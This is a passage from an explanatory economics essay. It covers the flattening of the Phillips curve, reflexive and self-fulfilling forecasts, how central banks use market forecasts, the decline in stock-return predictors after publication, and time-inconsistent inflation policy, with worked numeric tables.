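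One possible explanation is better policy, acting like the thermostat. Another is that people's long-run expectations of inflation had become steadier. A third is that the Phillips curve itself had become flatter, so that firms no longer raised prices as much when demand was strong. Economists also suspected that their measures of idle capacity were wrong, or that wages had begun to respond differently to unemployment. In *What's Up with the Phillips Curve?*, Del Negro, Lenza and colleagues (2020) found little support for either of these last two explanations. After 1990, unemployment, hours worked and labour costs moved together much as they had before, and wages still responded to the business cycle more than prices did.

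### A credit squeeze as a test

Del Negro and colleagues then looked for evidence that would distinguish good policy from a smaller slope. If policy is hiding the curve, the central bank must be cancelling demand shocks, so these shocks should have little effect on unemployment. If the slope is small, demand shocks will still move unemployment but hardly move inflation.

Del Negro and colleagues used sudden rises in the excess bond premium as their demand shock. This premium is the part of companies' borrowing costs that their risk of default doesn't explain, and when it jumps, companies and their customers spend less. Before 1990, inflation fell significantly after such a shock. After 1990, it barely reacted, although unemployment still rose substantially. Del Negro and colleagues also estimated a model of the whole economy, which broadly reproduced these facts when they let only the slope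 of the Phillips curve change after 1990, but not when they let only policy change. They concluded that the slope had fallen a great deal, though not to zero, and that the evidence that policy contributed was weaker.

The test is good, but its result depends on the credit squeeze being purely a demand shock. A squeeze may also raise costs for firms that rely on loans, which would hold prices up even if the slope had not changed. Vansteenberghe reports that Bergholt, Furlanetto and Vaccaro-Grange paid more attention to supply shocks and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the slope was fairly stable while the way policy and demand responded to inflation changed a lot.

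Better policy might itself make the slope smaller. Del Negro and colleagues mention a model by Afrouzi and Yang in which firms pay less attention to economy-wide shocks when the central bank is committed to steady inflation. In that case, firms have adapted to the policy, and the slope would grow again if the commitment weakened.

### Texas and Illinois

Hazell and colleagues focused on expectations. When people come to expect higher or lower inflation in the long run, today's inflation moves by the same amount, because firms set prices with the future in mind. Suppose the Federal Reserve tightens policy, unemployment rises, and people gradually accept that inflation will stay lower. Both the higher unemployment and the lower expectations then reduce inflation, but an economist who looks only at unemployment and inflation will attribute the whole fall to unemployment and estimate far too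 steep a curve.

Comparing states avoids this problem. Nakamura (2022), a co-author of the study, gives the example of a recession in Texas but not in Illinois, and asks how much further inflation falls in Texas. Something like this happened in the mid-1980s, when oil prices collapsed and Texas went into recession while unemployment kept falling in most other states. Beliefs about the Federal Reserve's long-run policy affect both states equally, and both have the same interest rate, so neither those beliefs nor the Federal Reserve's reaction affects the difference in inflation between them. Fitzgerald, Jones and Kulish used state data for the same reason, arguing that national data may show little about the curve when a central bank is targeting inflation.

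No such state price indexes existed, so Hazell and colleagues built them from the individual prices behind the US consumer price index for 1978 to 2018. They focused on things people buy locally, such as restaurant meals, because many other goods sell at one national price. The table gives their slope estimates.

| | 1978–1990 | 1991–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Including changes in the whole country over time | 0.0278 | 0.0002 |
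| Using only differences between states at the same date | 0.0107 | 0.0050 |

The figures are small because each measures the effect of one quarter's unemployment on one quarter's inflation. The total effect is much larger because high unemployment usually lasts and firms look ahead when they set prices. Rents also respond about four times as strongly as other local prices. After adjusting for both, the estimates for the full period imply that an extra percentage point of unemployment lowers annual inflation by about a third of a percentage point.

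In the first row of the table, the slope falls by a factor of about 100. In the second, it falls by about half, and the difference between the periods is not statistically significant. Some fall would make sense, because American firms change their prices about 40% less often than in the early 1980s, as Ball and colleagues' theory predicts when inflation is lower. But most of the apparent flattening in national data seems to come from expectations that stopped moving.

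This changes the account of the Volcker disinflation. Hazell and colleagues estimate that the roughly 5-point rise in unemployment between 1979 and 1982 lowered inflation by only about 2 points. Long-run inflation expectations fell by about 4 points between 1981 and 1986, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the fall in core inflation. This decline took several years, which may be why Blanchard saw little direct effect of the new policy on the Phillips curve up to 1982. The same small slope fits the years after 2008, when inflation fell about as much as that slope predicts.

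The state estimates also limit how much the thermostat argument can explain. If good policy had been hiding a steep curve, comparing states should have revealed it, but the comparison showed a shallow one. After 1990 the slope is larger between states than in the national data, as the thermostat argument predicts, but both estimates are too imprecise for the difference to be strong evidence. Hazell and colleagues also need a model to estimate the national slope from state data, because a boom in Texas differs in several ways from a national one.

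### Steadier expectations and two different curves

In *Anchored Inflation Expectations and the Slope of the Phillips Curve*, Jørgensen and Lansing (2024) used national data from 1960 to 2019 and also found a stable slope once they allowed for changes in how firmly people's expectations were anchored. They argue that these changes explain why one version of the Phillips curve flattened while another reappeared.

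In the next table, inflation again exceeds expected inflation by half a percentage point for each point that unemployment is below a natural rate of 5%. Inflation starts at 2%.

| Year | Unemployment | Inflation if people expect last year's rate | Inflation if people always expect 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| 3 | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| 4 | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 5 | 7% | 3% | 1% |
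| 6 | 7% | 2% | 1% |

Relating the yearly change in inflation to unemployment gives a slope of 0.5 in the third column but 0.25 in the last. Relating the level of inflation to unemployment, as Phillips did with wages, gives 0.25 in the third column and 0.5 in the last. The true slope is 0.5 throughout. Better anchoring therefore makes the first curve look flatter and the second look steeper. Jørgensen and Lansing report that American data have shown both changes since the late 1990s. If the link between unemployment and inflation had weakened in general, the second curve would not have become steeper.

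*Did the Federal Reserve Break the Phillips Curve?*, by Bundick and Smith, provides more direct evidence. If expectations are anchored, news about current inflation should not change what investors expect many years ahead. In the United States, that response became indistinguishable from zero after the Federal Reserve announced a numerical inflation target, but a similar announcement failed to anchor expectations in Japan. The American target dates only from 2012, so it can't explain the flattening of the curve already visible in the 1990s, although expectations had been growing steadier well before the target was announced.

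Steadier expectations, unlike the thermostat example, involve a change in the public's behaviour. People stopped projecting recent inflation forward because policy had given them less reason to, which is the kind of response Lucas had in mind. The effect of unemployment on prices can survive this change even though the correlation economists used to measure it does not. Del Negro and colleagues think the influence ran mostly the other way, with a flatter curve making inflation stable and stable inflation keeping expectations steady. But before 1990 a credit squeeze may have lowered inflation partly by lowering expectations. If so, some of the change they attribute to the slope is due to expectations. The state data seem the better guide because comparing states removes the influence of expectations.

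### Did the curve steepen again?

Two kinds of evidence suggest that inflation became more responsive around the pandemic. Vansteenberghe reports that Inoue, Rossi and Wang, who let the slope of the American Phillips curve vary over time, found that it weakened from the early 1980s and had steepened again by the pandemic. *The awakening of inflation and the return of the Phillips curve* (2026) finds a similar return in the euro area and draws attention to how often firms change their prices. Cavallo and colleagues had found that prices changed substantially more often after the energy shocks of 2021–22. In the theory of Ball and colleagues, more frequent price changes make the slope steeper.

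Before the pandemic, Gagnon and Collins (2019) suggested in *Low Inflation Bends the Phillips Curve* that the curve is flat when inflation is low and steeper when it is higher. If so, a steeper slope in 2022 would not require a change in behaviour, only a move to another part of the same curve. *The intermittent Phillips curve* (2025) instead separates lasting changes in unemployment from brief ones, which affect inflation differently, and argues that earlier work found puzzles because it treated the two alike.

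If the thermostat argument is right, the correlation should also return when a central bank fails to offset a boom. These explanations are hard to separate with data from the pandemic years, because energy prices and broken supply chains were pushing up inflation just as economies reopened. Such cost pressures drove much of the inflation in the euro area in particular. When they hit while output is recovering, the Phillips curve looks steeper than it is.

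### Why failed forecasts prove little

Atkeson and Ohanian found in 2001 that forecasts based on unemployment and its natural rate were no more accurate than assuming that next year's inflation would equal last year's. Many economists took this as evidence that the Phillips curve had disappeared.

But a competent central bank uses the same information as the forecasters. If low unemployment points to higher inflation next year, the bank raises interest rates and prevents most of it. The inflation that remains comes from shocks the bank did not foresee or chose to accept. Forecasters could not have predicted the unforeseen shocks either, so unemployment adds little to a naive forecast even though it still affects prices.

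Poor forecasts are equally consistent with a relationship that has really disappeared, so they can't settle the matter. Stock and Watson found in 2007 that economic activity and changes in inflation still moved together over the business cycle about as closely as before. They later traced this to prices that statisticians measure well and that depend mainly on domestic conditions. Barnichon and Mesters used past surprises in monetary policy to isolate changes in unemployment that did not come from cost-push shocks. In the house example, this is like studying the days when somebody knocked the dial by accident. For 1969 to 2007, they found that an extra point of unemployment lowered inflation by 0.42 points, and that conventional methods substantially underestimated the effect.

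### Telling offsetting from adaptation

The same kind of accident can help distinguish a hidden relationship from one that has changed because people adapted. A shock that the central bank misses should affect inflation as much as it did in the past if the bank has merely been offsetting demand, but differently if people have adapted. The shock has to come from outside the bank's ordinary decisions, for example from a regional slump or a policy error, because those decisions respond to the inflation that economists are trying to explain.

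The central bank's interest rate record is another clue to whether policy is hiding the Phillips curve. A thermostat keeps a house warm by making the boiler burn more fuel on cold days, and without the boiler the indoor temperature would follow the weather. Similarly, a bank that is keeping inflation steady should be raising interest rates when demand is strong. If inflation stays steady while demand swings widely and the bank's rate hardly moves, something else must be stabilizing inflation. Without this check, officials could defend any useless policy by saying that its effects were invisible because it worked so well.

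In July 2019 Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, said that the strong relationship between slack and inflation of fifty years earlier had "gone away" (quoted in Jørgensen and Lansing). That was a fair description of the correlation, but it would be a dangerous reason to stop responding to demand. In the McLeay and Tenreyro example, a central bank that estimates a slope of zero from its data might decide not to restrain a boom. If output then rises 4% above its sustainable level, inflation rises by 2 percentage points, because the true slope is still 0.5.

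With a slope as small as the one Hazell and colleagues found, the mistake would be harder to notice. Unemployment could fall 2 points below its natural rate and add only about 0.7 points to inflation, and officials might conclude that they had been right to relax. But a 2-point rise in long-run expectations would add the full 2 points. People might revise those expectations only after watching the bank do nothing for several years, and by then higher expectations would be keeping inflation up more than low unemployment.

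## Reflexivity: forecasts and findings that change what they describe

A central bank or the public can make an inflation forecast wrong by acting on it. They can also help make it come true. If economists forecast that prices will rise by 6%, a shopkeeper who reads this may raise her own prices by 6%, whatever she had planned before. An economy is **reflexive** because its members learn what economists say about them and act on it, so a forecast or a research finding can change what it describes. Astronomers don't have this problem, because predicting a comet's arrival doesn't change the date.

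The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). If a forecaster adjusted the figure to allow for the public's reaction, people would react to the adjusted figure, and so on forever.

In 1948 the American sociologist Robert Merton described predictions that become true because people believe them. In his example, depositors hear a false rumour that a sound bank is about to fail. Suppose the bank owes them £100 million and has £10 million in cash and £100 million in loans. Given time to collect the loans, it can pay everyone. But if all its depositors demand their money today, it has to sell the loans in a hurry for only £80 million. It then has £90 million in total and fails, so a prediction that was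 wrong about the bank's health appears to have been right.

### When a published forecast can be right

Suppose inflation is 2% plus half of the published inflation forecast, because firms consult the forecast when they set prices. Suppose also that the price of a crop is £6 per tonne minus half of the published price forecast, because farmers plant more when economists forecast a high price.

| Published forecast (f) | Inflation (2 + 0.5f) | Crop price (6 − 0.5f) |
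|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 |

If the forecaster predicts 2% inflation, the result is 3%, and correcting the forecast to 3% produces 3.5%, much as Morgenstern feared. But a forecast of 4% comes true, and the forecaster can find that number before publishing by solving f = 2 + 0.5f, where f is the forecast. For the crop price, solving f = 6 − 0.5f also gives 4. An accurate forecast therefore exists in both cases, even though firms push inflation towards the forecast and farmers push the price away from it.

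In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and the American economist Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls, proved that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. A correct forecast exists if their reaction is continuous, meaning a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, and bounded, meaning the outcome stays within fixed limits.

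An election poll shows how a published forecast can be correct even when voters react to it. A candidate's share of the vote must lie between 0% and 100%, so the result can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%. As the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the result therefore goes from being at or above the forecast to being at or below it. If the result never jumps, it must equal the forecast somewhere along the way. Mathematicians call such a value a **fixed point**. For forecasts of several variables at once, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon relied on a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer.

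The proof fails if the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly. A candidate's supporters might rally when the poll gives her 50% or less, so that she gets 60%, but stay at home when it gives her more, so that she gets 40%. No published figure would then be correct. Real voters are unlikely to switch all at once, since some need more encouragement than others, but both reactions are plausible. In prediction markets, people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a study of these markets, forecasts are most likely to fulfil themselves when there is no rival signal, such as a trusted poll. They are most likely to defeat themselves when the favourite's supporters think the result is certain, or when the other side mobilises to prevent it.

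### Finding the right forecast

Publishing a correct forecast seems harder than Grunberg and Modigliani concluded. They thought the main difficulty in social prediction was getting a private forecast right, and that publishing it added no great obstacle. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster has to know the whole reaction to the forecast, including how far people will believe it. In the inflation example, suppose firms expect inflation halfway between the forecast, f, and 2%. Inflation is then 2.5 + 0.25f, and the only correct forecast is about 3.3%. A forecaster who assumed that firms would fully believe the forecast would publish 4%, and inflation would be 3.5%.

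There may also be more than one correct forecast. In Merton's example, a forecast that the bank will survive or that it will fail is correct if depositors believe it. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either forecast. A trusted forecaster therefore chooses which outcome will happen, and a responsible one would consider more than accuracy when choosing.

Palacio-Vera traces the difference to two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, while "trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. In his model, people revise their expectations after each mistake. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker and trusts the forecaster, a public forecast can be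 correct even when nobody could have predicted the outcome privately, because everyone learns from the forecast what the others will do.

The theorem also does not provide a way to reach the right forecast by trial and error. In the inflation example, a forecaster who always publishes the last outcome goes from 2% to 3%, 3.5% and 3.75%, steadily approaching 4%. But if a forecast of f produced an outcome of 12 − 2f, the same method would go from 5 to 2, 8 and −4, moving further each time from the correct forecast, which is still 4. Grunberg and Modigliani defended their theorem against this confusion in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), a reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, who had taken them to mean that the forecaster eventually catches up with the public.

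Their conditions are also harder to meet when the economy is uncertain and the forecast must be statistically correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public forecast unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo offers a partial solution to these problems. He proves that a forecaster can learn from past forecasts and their outcomes without knowing in advance how people will react, even if the reaction jumps. The method may require choosing forecasts partly at random, and the forecasts match outcomes only on average. In the example of the rallying supporters, a pollster could publish 50% half the time and 51% the other half. The results would average 50%, close to the average forecast, although each forecast would miss by about 10 points.

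Matching outcomes on average is a low standard, as Perdomo stresses. Suppose each bank's chance of failing always equals the published chance. A forecaster who publishes 50% for every bank is right on average, because half of them fail, but the forecast doesn't help anyone tell which half. If the forecaster published 0% instead, no bank would fail and the forecast would be right about every one.

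### Rational expectations as a fixed point

Muth's farmers, whose expectations came true only at £5, face the same problem as the forecaster, except that nobody publishes the figure for them. Rational expectations are a fixed point of the kind Grunberg and Modigliani studied, because they come true when everyone acts on them. Changing the policy rule moves the fixed point, so Lucas wanted economists to solve their models again for each new rule.

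This answers Morgenstern, because if people already act on the correct model of the economy, economists can publish it without changing anything. But the theory has the same gaps as the theorem. If farmers always expected last year's price, the price would keep alternating between £6 and £4. And in models with several fixed points, rational expectations alone don't determine which one people will expect.

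*Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes a model by Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and J. Doyne Farmer in which learning from experience fails to keep people close to a fixed point, contrary to what economists often argue. The chance of an event depends on how likely people think it is on average, as with business confidence, and the relationship is S-shaped. People learn from what happens but gradually forget the past, and they sometimes make mistakes or die and are replaced by newcomers. Average belief appears to settle near a fixed point, then suddenly reverses. The reversals become rarer when people forget more slowly, but they never stop, and people never come to agree. A forecaster who studied one of the long calm periods would see what looked like successful learning.

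Rational expectations can still be a useful assumption. In the crop example, farmers who adjusted their forecasts gradually would soon predict a price near £5. The assumption is least reliable where people want to do what others are doing, as in bank runs and perhaps investment booms.

### A central bank that steers by other people's forecasts

When American money targets failed in the 1980s, some officials looked for replacements in financial and commodity markets. In 1987 Wayne Angell, a governor of the Federal Reserve, proposed using commodity prices to adjust its ranges for money growth. A year later Manuel Johnson, its vice chairman, suggested that interest-rate spreads and exchange rates could also give early warning of inflation. These prices were appealing because they responded quickly to investors' expectations, but Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*,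 thought this was a reason to be wary of them.

He explained why with a very simple economy:

inflation = s + u + random shock

Here inflation is measured from its target, s is inflationary pressure and u is the effect of policy. A private forecaster can see s, but the central bank sees only the published forecast, f. For each point of forecast inflation, the bank tightens policy enough to lower inflation by A points, so u = −Af. The forecaster knows this and predicts s − Af. Since that prediction is the published forecast, f = s − Af, which gives f = s/(1 + A). In the table, s is 4 points.

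| Tightening per point of forecast (A) | Forecast, and inflation before the random shock | Tightening per point needed to offset all the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 10 |

For each point of forecast inflation above target, the bank always needs to respond by one more point than it does. When it responds more strongly, the forecaster expects lower inflation and publishes a lower forecast, so offsetting the same pressure requires a still larger response to each point. If the bank offset all the pressure, the forecast would always equal the target, and the bank could not use it to decide when to act. Since the bank has no other information, it cannot offset all the pressure.

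The bank could get close to its target by choosing a very large A. With A at 99, a pressure of 4 points leads to inflation of only 0.04. But an error of 0.1 points in the forecast would then move policy by almost 10 points. Woodford rejected such a rule because it gives the forecaster extreme power over the economy and relies on the forecaster never having a reason to use that power.

Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found the same circularity in a fuller model, where prices adjust slowly and shocks affect both demand and supply. If the central bank tries to keep private inflation forecasts exactly on target, usually no set of rational expectations is consistent with its policy, and similar policies are likely to work badly. Other rules based on forecasts can allow several outcomes, including some in which inflation rises only because people expect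 it to.

Woodford's earlier paper gives an example of such self-fulfilling inflation. In it, a central bank creates more money whenever short-term interest rates rise above longer-term ones, because it takes this as a sign that the public needs more money. A weak response steadies the economy, but if the response is strong enough, an unfounded expectation of inflation can come true. The expectation raises short-term rates, the bank creates more money in response, and prices rise.

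Bernanke and Woodford concluded that private forecasts can be useful but that a central bank has to rely on its own structural model. Woodford distinguished forecasts of inflation from indicators that measure its causes, such as a shortage of workers. When everyone trusts the bank to prevent inflation, the indicators of its causes still give warning, but the forecasts don't, because forecasters have already allowed for what the bank will do. To use a structural model, however, the bank needs to know how policy and its other indicators affect inflation, which economists still dispute.

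### Investors who watch the central bank

Central banks consult market prices alongside other evidence. Morris and Shin (2018), in *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices*, ask how much weight those prices should get. They borrow the American economist Paul Samuelson's image of a monkey that reacts to its own reflection the first time it sees a mirror.

In Morris and Shin's model, each investor has some private information about the economy and hears a fashionable opinion that everyone shares. The central bank announces a rule for setting policy that combines market prices with its own survey. It wants its policy to match the state of the economy, while investors mainly want to guess what the bank will do. The more the bank relies on market prices, the more each investor has to guess what other investors think, which makes the shared opinion more useful and private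 information less useful. The table uses Morris and Shin's example, in which the survey and the shared opinion are equally accurate and each investor's private information is twice as precise. The errors in the last column follow from their formula.

| Bank's weight on market prices | Investors' weight on private information | Expected squared error of policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
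| 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The best weight for the bank to put on market prices is 0.63. A bank that relied entirely on these prices would do no better than one that ignored them, because investors would repeat the shared opinion back to it. A bank that could not commit to a rule would use a weight of 0.71, because it is tempted to rely on prices a little more once investors have traded, and investors allow for this when they trade.

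Morris and Shin suggest that something similar may have happened with inflation swaps, contracts in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays the actual inflation rate. The fixed rate ought to reflect expected inflation, but especially after 2014, it moved in step with the interest rate on ordinary bonds. Investors may have taken each fall in the swap rate as a sign that central banks would ease policy, and bought bonds in advance. Morris and Shin accept that this is only one possible explanation, since low bond yields may also have made the fixed payments more attractive.

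Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, had raised the problem in a 2004 speech, *What Policymakers Can Learn from Asset Prices*. He said that a policy of meeting investors' expectations "quickly degenerates into a hall of mirrors". He still wanted to know what investors expected, to check whether they had understood and believed the Federal Reserve. He also gave simpler reasons for caution about market measures of expected inflation, which would apply even if investors never thought about the central bank. The gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-linked bonds includes a payment for inflation risk, which economists put at between 0.35 and 1 percentage point, and it is distorted when inflation-linked bonds are hard to sell.

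### What people learn from a change in interest rates

People may also treat the central bank's own decisions as forecasts. If the bank unexpectedly raises its rate, a firm might expect weaker sales because borrowing has become more expensive. Or the firm might think the bank has seen signs of strong demand, and expect better sales. Economists call this second response an **information effect**. If it is large, a rate rise will restrain the economy less than the bank intends, at least at first.

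For this to happen, people must believe that the bank knows something they don't. Romer and Romer (1996), in *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, found that the Federal Reserve did have considerable information about future inflation beyond what commercial forecasters knew. In 2018 Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson reported that private forecasters tended to raise their growth forecasts after an unexpected increase in American interest rates, which is consistent with an information effect.

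Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson disputed this interpretation in 2023. They argued that good economic news leads forecasters to expect more growth and the Federal Reserve to raise its rate by more than investors had expected. Forecasts and rates then rise together even if nobody learns anything about the economy from the rate. Once Bauer and Swanson controlled for news that was public before the announcement, little of the information effect remained.

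Their explanation seems the simpler one for most announcements, because it doesn't require the bank to know anything investors don't. But investors still learn from the rate how strongly the bank responds to news. Frankel and Kartik, in *What Kind of Transparency?*, quote a 2003 remark by Bernanke that covers both views. He said the effect of a policy action can depend on what people infer about the information behind it and about the policymaker's objectives.

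### Stock returns before and after publication

In most of these cases, economists can't see what would have happened without the forecast. Stock-market research is a rare case where they can compare a relationship before and after its publication. Finance journals have published many characteristics that seem to predict which shares will do well, such as a company's size or its recent returns. If investors read about one and buy the recommended shares, they push up the price and reduce the later return. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) presents this as a general property of competitive markets, where investors trade on any predictable profit until only a fair reward for risk remains.

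McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tested 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 academic studies, using data up to 2013. For most predictors, they formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the lowest. They then divided each predictor's history into three periods.

| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated fall from the original return |
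|---|---|---|---|
| Data used in the original study | 323 months | 0.582% | |
| Later data, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The estimated falls compare each predictor with its own earlier returns, so they differ slightly from what the simple averages would give.

McLean and Pontiff used the gap between the end of a study's data and its publication to separate the effect of publication from luck. Researchers who pick the best of many predictors are partly picking lucky ones, as were the officials who chose the steadiest monetary aggregates. The effect of luck should disappear in new data, whether or not anyone has read the study, so the 26% fall before publication measures luck and other statistical bias. McLean and Pontiff regard that figure as an upper limit on the bias, because some investors will have seen early drafts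 and begun trading. They attribute the further fall of 32 percentage points to publication.

The result also holds when published and unpublished predictors are compared in the same month, which removes any general decline in returns as trading became cheaper. After publication, investors traded the relevant shares more and bet more heavily against those with poor predicted returns. Predictors that relied on shares that are cheap and safe to trade also had lower returns after publication, as expected if investors were competing to exploit the predictors.

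However, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, found almost the same decline in the returns of unpublished predictors. They searched 29,000 accounting ratios by computer for ones that predicted returns in the same periods as about 200 published predictors. After those periods ended, the published predictors kept 53% of their original return and the ratios found by the search kept 51%. The timing of the decline was also similar. Journals usually published a predictor about five years after its data ended, so McLean and Pontiff could have mistaken a decline that comes with time for an effect of publication.

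The comparison doesn't rule out an effect of publication, though. Many of the computer's ratios were variations on published ideas, such as betting against companies that invest heavily, so investors who had read the journals may have traded on those ratios too. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) argues more generally that a falling return doesn't by itself show that investors have crowded into a strategy.

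Evidence from abroad also has two possible explanations. *Anomalies across the globe* covers 241 predictors in 39 stock markets and reports a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States. Investors may have found the predictors harder to exploit elsewhere. But researchers discovered many of them in American data, so if the original results were partly luck, American returns would also have fallen most.

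Publication probably reduces returns, but the 32-point figure is less certain than it first appeared, and some returns remain. According to *What Useful Alphas?* (2026), the typical predictor earned about 0.48% a month across all shares up to 2005 and 0.19% afterwards. Among large companies, whose shares are the easiest to trade, it earned only 0.07% a month after 2005.

### Soros, Hacking and MacKenzie

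The investor George Soros based his account of financial booms on reflexivity. Banks lend against property according to its value, but their lending helps to raise that value, which makes further lending look safe. The belief that property is good security is partly self-fulfilling until lending slows, when prices and lending fall together. Soros concluded that markets don't simply move towards a stable equilibrium. His account describes past booms well but does little to help predict when one will end.

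The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effects" for a similar process in the classification of people. Someone with a psychiatric diagnosis may learn how doctors expect such patients to behave and start to behave differently. Doctors then have to revise the description, and patients may respond to the new one.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how economic theories change markets, an effect he called performativity. His best-known case is the formula for pricing share options that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. Prices on the new options exchange in Chicago did not fit the formula well at first. Traders then began to use it, some of them carrying printed sheets of its results, and prices moved closer to it. The fit worsened again after the stock-market crash of 1987. The early improvement does not prove that the formula shaped the market, because trading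 also became cheaper and easier in those years, which would have brought prices closer to a correct formula anyway.

All three thought that people's response to ideas about themselves sets the social world apart from nature, and *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* likewise claims that reflexivity has no analogue in physics. This is wrong about feedback, because a prediction can change a physical outcome too. If a computer predicts where a missile will land and sends the prediction to the missile's steering, the prediction changes where it lands. The same equation, in which the outcome depends on the forecast, describes both the missile and the voter. Engineers also look for fixed points.

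But an engineer can look up how the steering responds and rely on it to respond the same way tomorrow, whereas voters who read that pollsters have begun to allow for their reaction can change it. Finding a description of people's reactions that will still hold after they have heard it is therefore a greater difficulty in social science than the feedback itself.

### Reacting to a policy and reacting to a finding

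Lucas's critique concerns how people respond to policy, which they can do without reading any economics. A firm that sees the government offer a tax credit every few years will delay buying machines, even if no economist has ever studied the credit. Investors who changed their portfolios after reading a finance journal, by contrast, were responding to a finding, and no government had changed any rule.

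A relationship can therefore pass Lucas's test, by staying the same when policy changes, and still fail once people know about it. The stock predictors had worked for an average of 27 years before the original studies' data ended, long enough for most of them to have lasted through several changes in monetary policy. If McLean and Pontiff are right, the predictors then weakened because journal articles had made them known.

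The two kinds of reaction also call for different precautions. An adviser who expects people to react to a policy has to work out their best response to it. An investor who has found a profitable pattern can keep quiet about it, but a government seldom can. Published findings are probably most disruptive in financial markets, because professional investors can make money from a journal article. American households learned little even about the Federal Reserve's inflation target, so few are likely to change their behaviour because of a new estimate of the Phillips curve. A lasting change of policy, however, affects everyone through prices, taxes and jobs.

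Woodford's *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* describes how the central banks of Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand publish projections of the economy based on how they intend to set interest rates. Each projection is both a forecast and an announcement of policy. A bank might also forecast what would happen at other interest rates. But *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that nobody can check a conditional forecast if its condition never occurs. The main projection may come true only if the public believes that the bank will set the rates it has described.

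## Credible promises and inflation targets

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why people may have good reason not to believe what a government or central bank says it will do. In one of their examples, a government that wants to keep houses off a flood plain announces that it will never build dams there. But if people build houses anyway, the government will want to protect them, so builders who understand this ignore the announcement.

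Economists call a policy like this **time-inconsistent**, because the government has good reason to announce it but later to do something else, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Kydland and Prescott applied the idea to inflation, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed it in 1983.

### Why zero inflation is hard to promise

In their account, as in Friedman's, only surprise inflation raises output:

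output above normal = b(π − πe)

Here π is inflation, πe is the rate people expected when they agreed their wages, and b is the extra output from each point of surprise. The government would like zero inflation, but it would also like output to be k above normal, perhaps because taxes keep normal output too low. It tries to minimise

loss = π² + λ(b(π − πe) − k)²

where λ is the weight it gives to output. The result follows in three steps:

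1. People form their expectation first, so the government takes πe as given when it chooses π.
2. A slight rise in π changes the first term at the rate 2π and the second at the rate 2λb(b(π − πe) − k). At the best choice these add up to zero.
3. People can work this out, so they expect the inflation that the government will choose. With π = πe the surprise disappears, which leaves π = λbk.

Output is then at its normal level, so the country has inflation of λbk and nothing to show for it.

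Suppose λ and b are both 1 and k is 3. The government's best choice in step 2 is then halfway between πe and 3%. If people expect 0%, the government chooses 1.5%, and if they expect 2%, it chooses 2.5%. Only an expectation of 3% comes true, so 3% is a fixed point, like the £5 price that Muth's farmers expect.

| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government chooses | Output compared with normal | Loss |
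|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% (it keeps its promise) | 0 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| 0% | 1.5% (it breaks its promise) | +1.5% | 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5 |
| 3% | 3% | 0 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| 3% | 0% | −3% | 0 + 36 = 36 |

The government does best in the second row, but it can reach that outcome only while people believe its promise. Once they expect it to cheat, it ends up in the third row, with twice the loss it would have had by keeping its word. It can't then simply start keeping its promise, because delivering zero inflation to people who expect 3% causes a recession (last row).

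In this example, inflation is too high even though the government and the public both know the correct model. The governments of the 1960s, by contrast, may have trusted a Phillips curve that was about to shift, and economists with a better model could have warned them.

### Reputation, conservative bankers and contracts

To protect its reputation, a government that faces the same public every year may keep its promise of low inflation. Barro and Gordon supposed that if it cheats, people expect high inflation the next year and then trust it again. In the example, cheating reduces this year's loss by 4.5 and adds 9 to next year's, so it is not worthwhile if the government gives next year's loss at least half the weight of this year's.

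A government close to an election may count next year's loss at only a quarter of its size. It can't credibly promise zero inflation, but it can promise 1%. Keeping that promise gives a loss of 10 and breaking it gives a loss of 8, so cheating gains 2. But cheating also adds 8 to next year's loss, which the government counts as 2, so it has no reason to cheat. The weak point is the assumption that people forgive the government after one year. If they stay suspicious for five years, a lower promise becomes believable, and the theory doesn't determine how long suspicion lasts.

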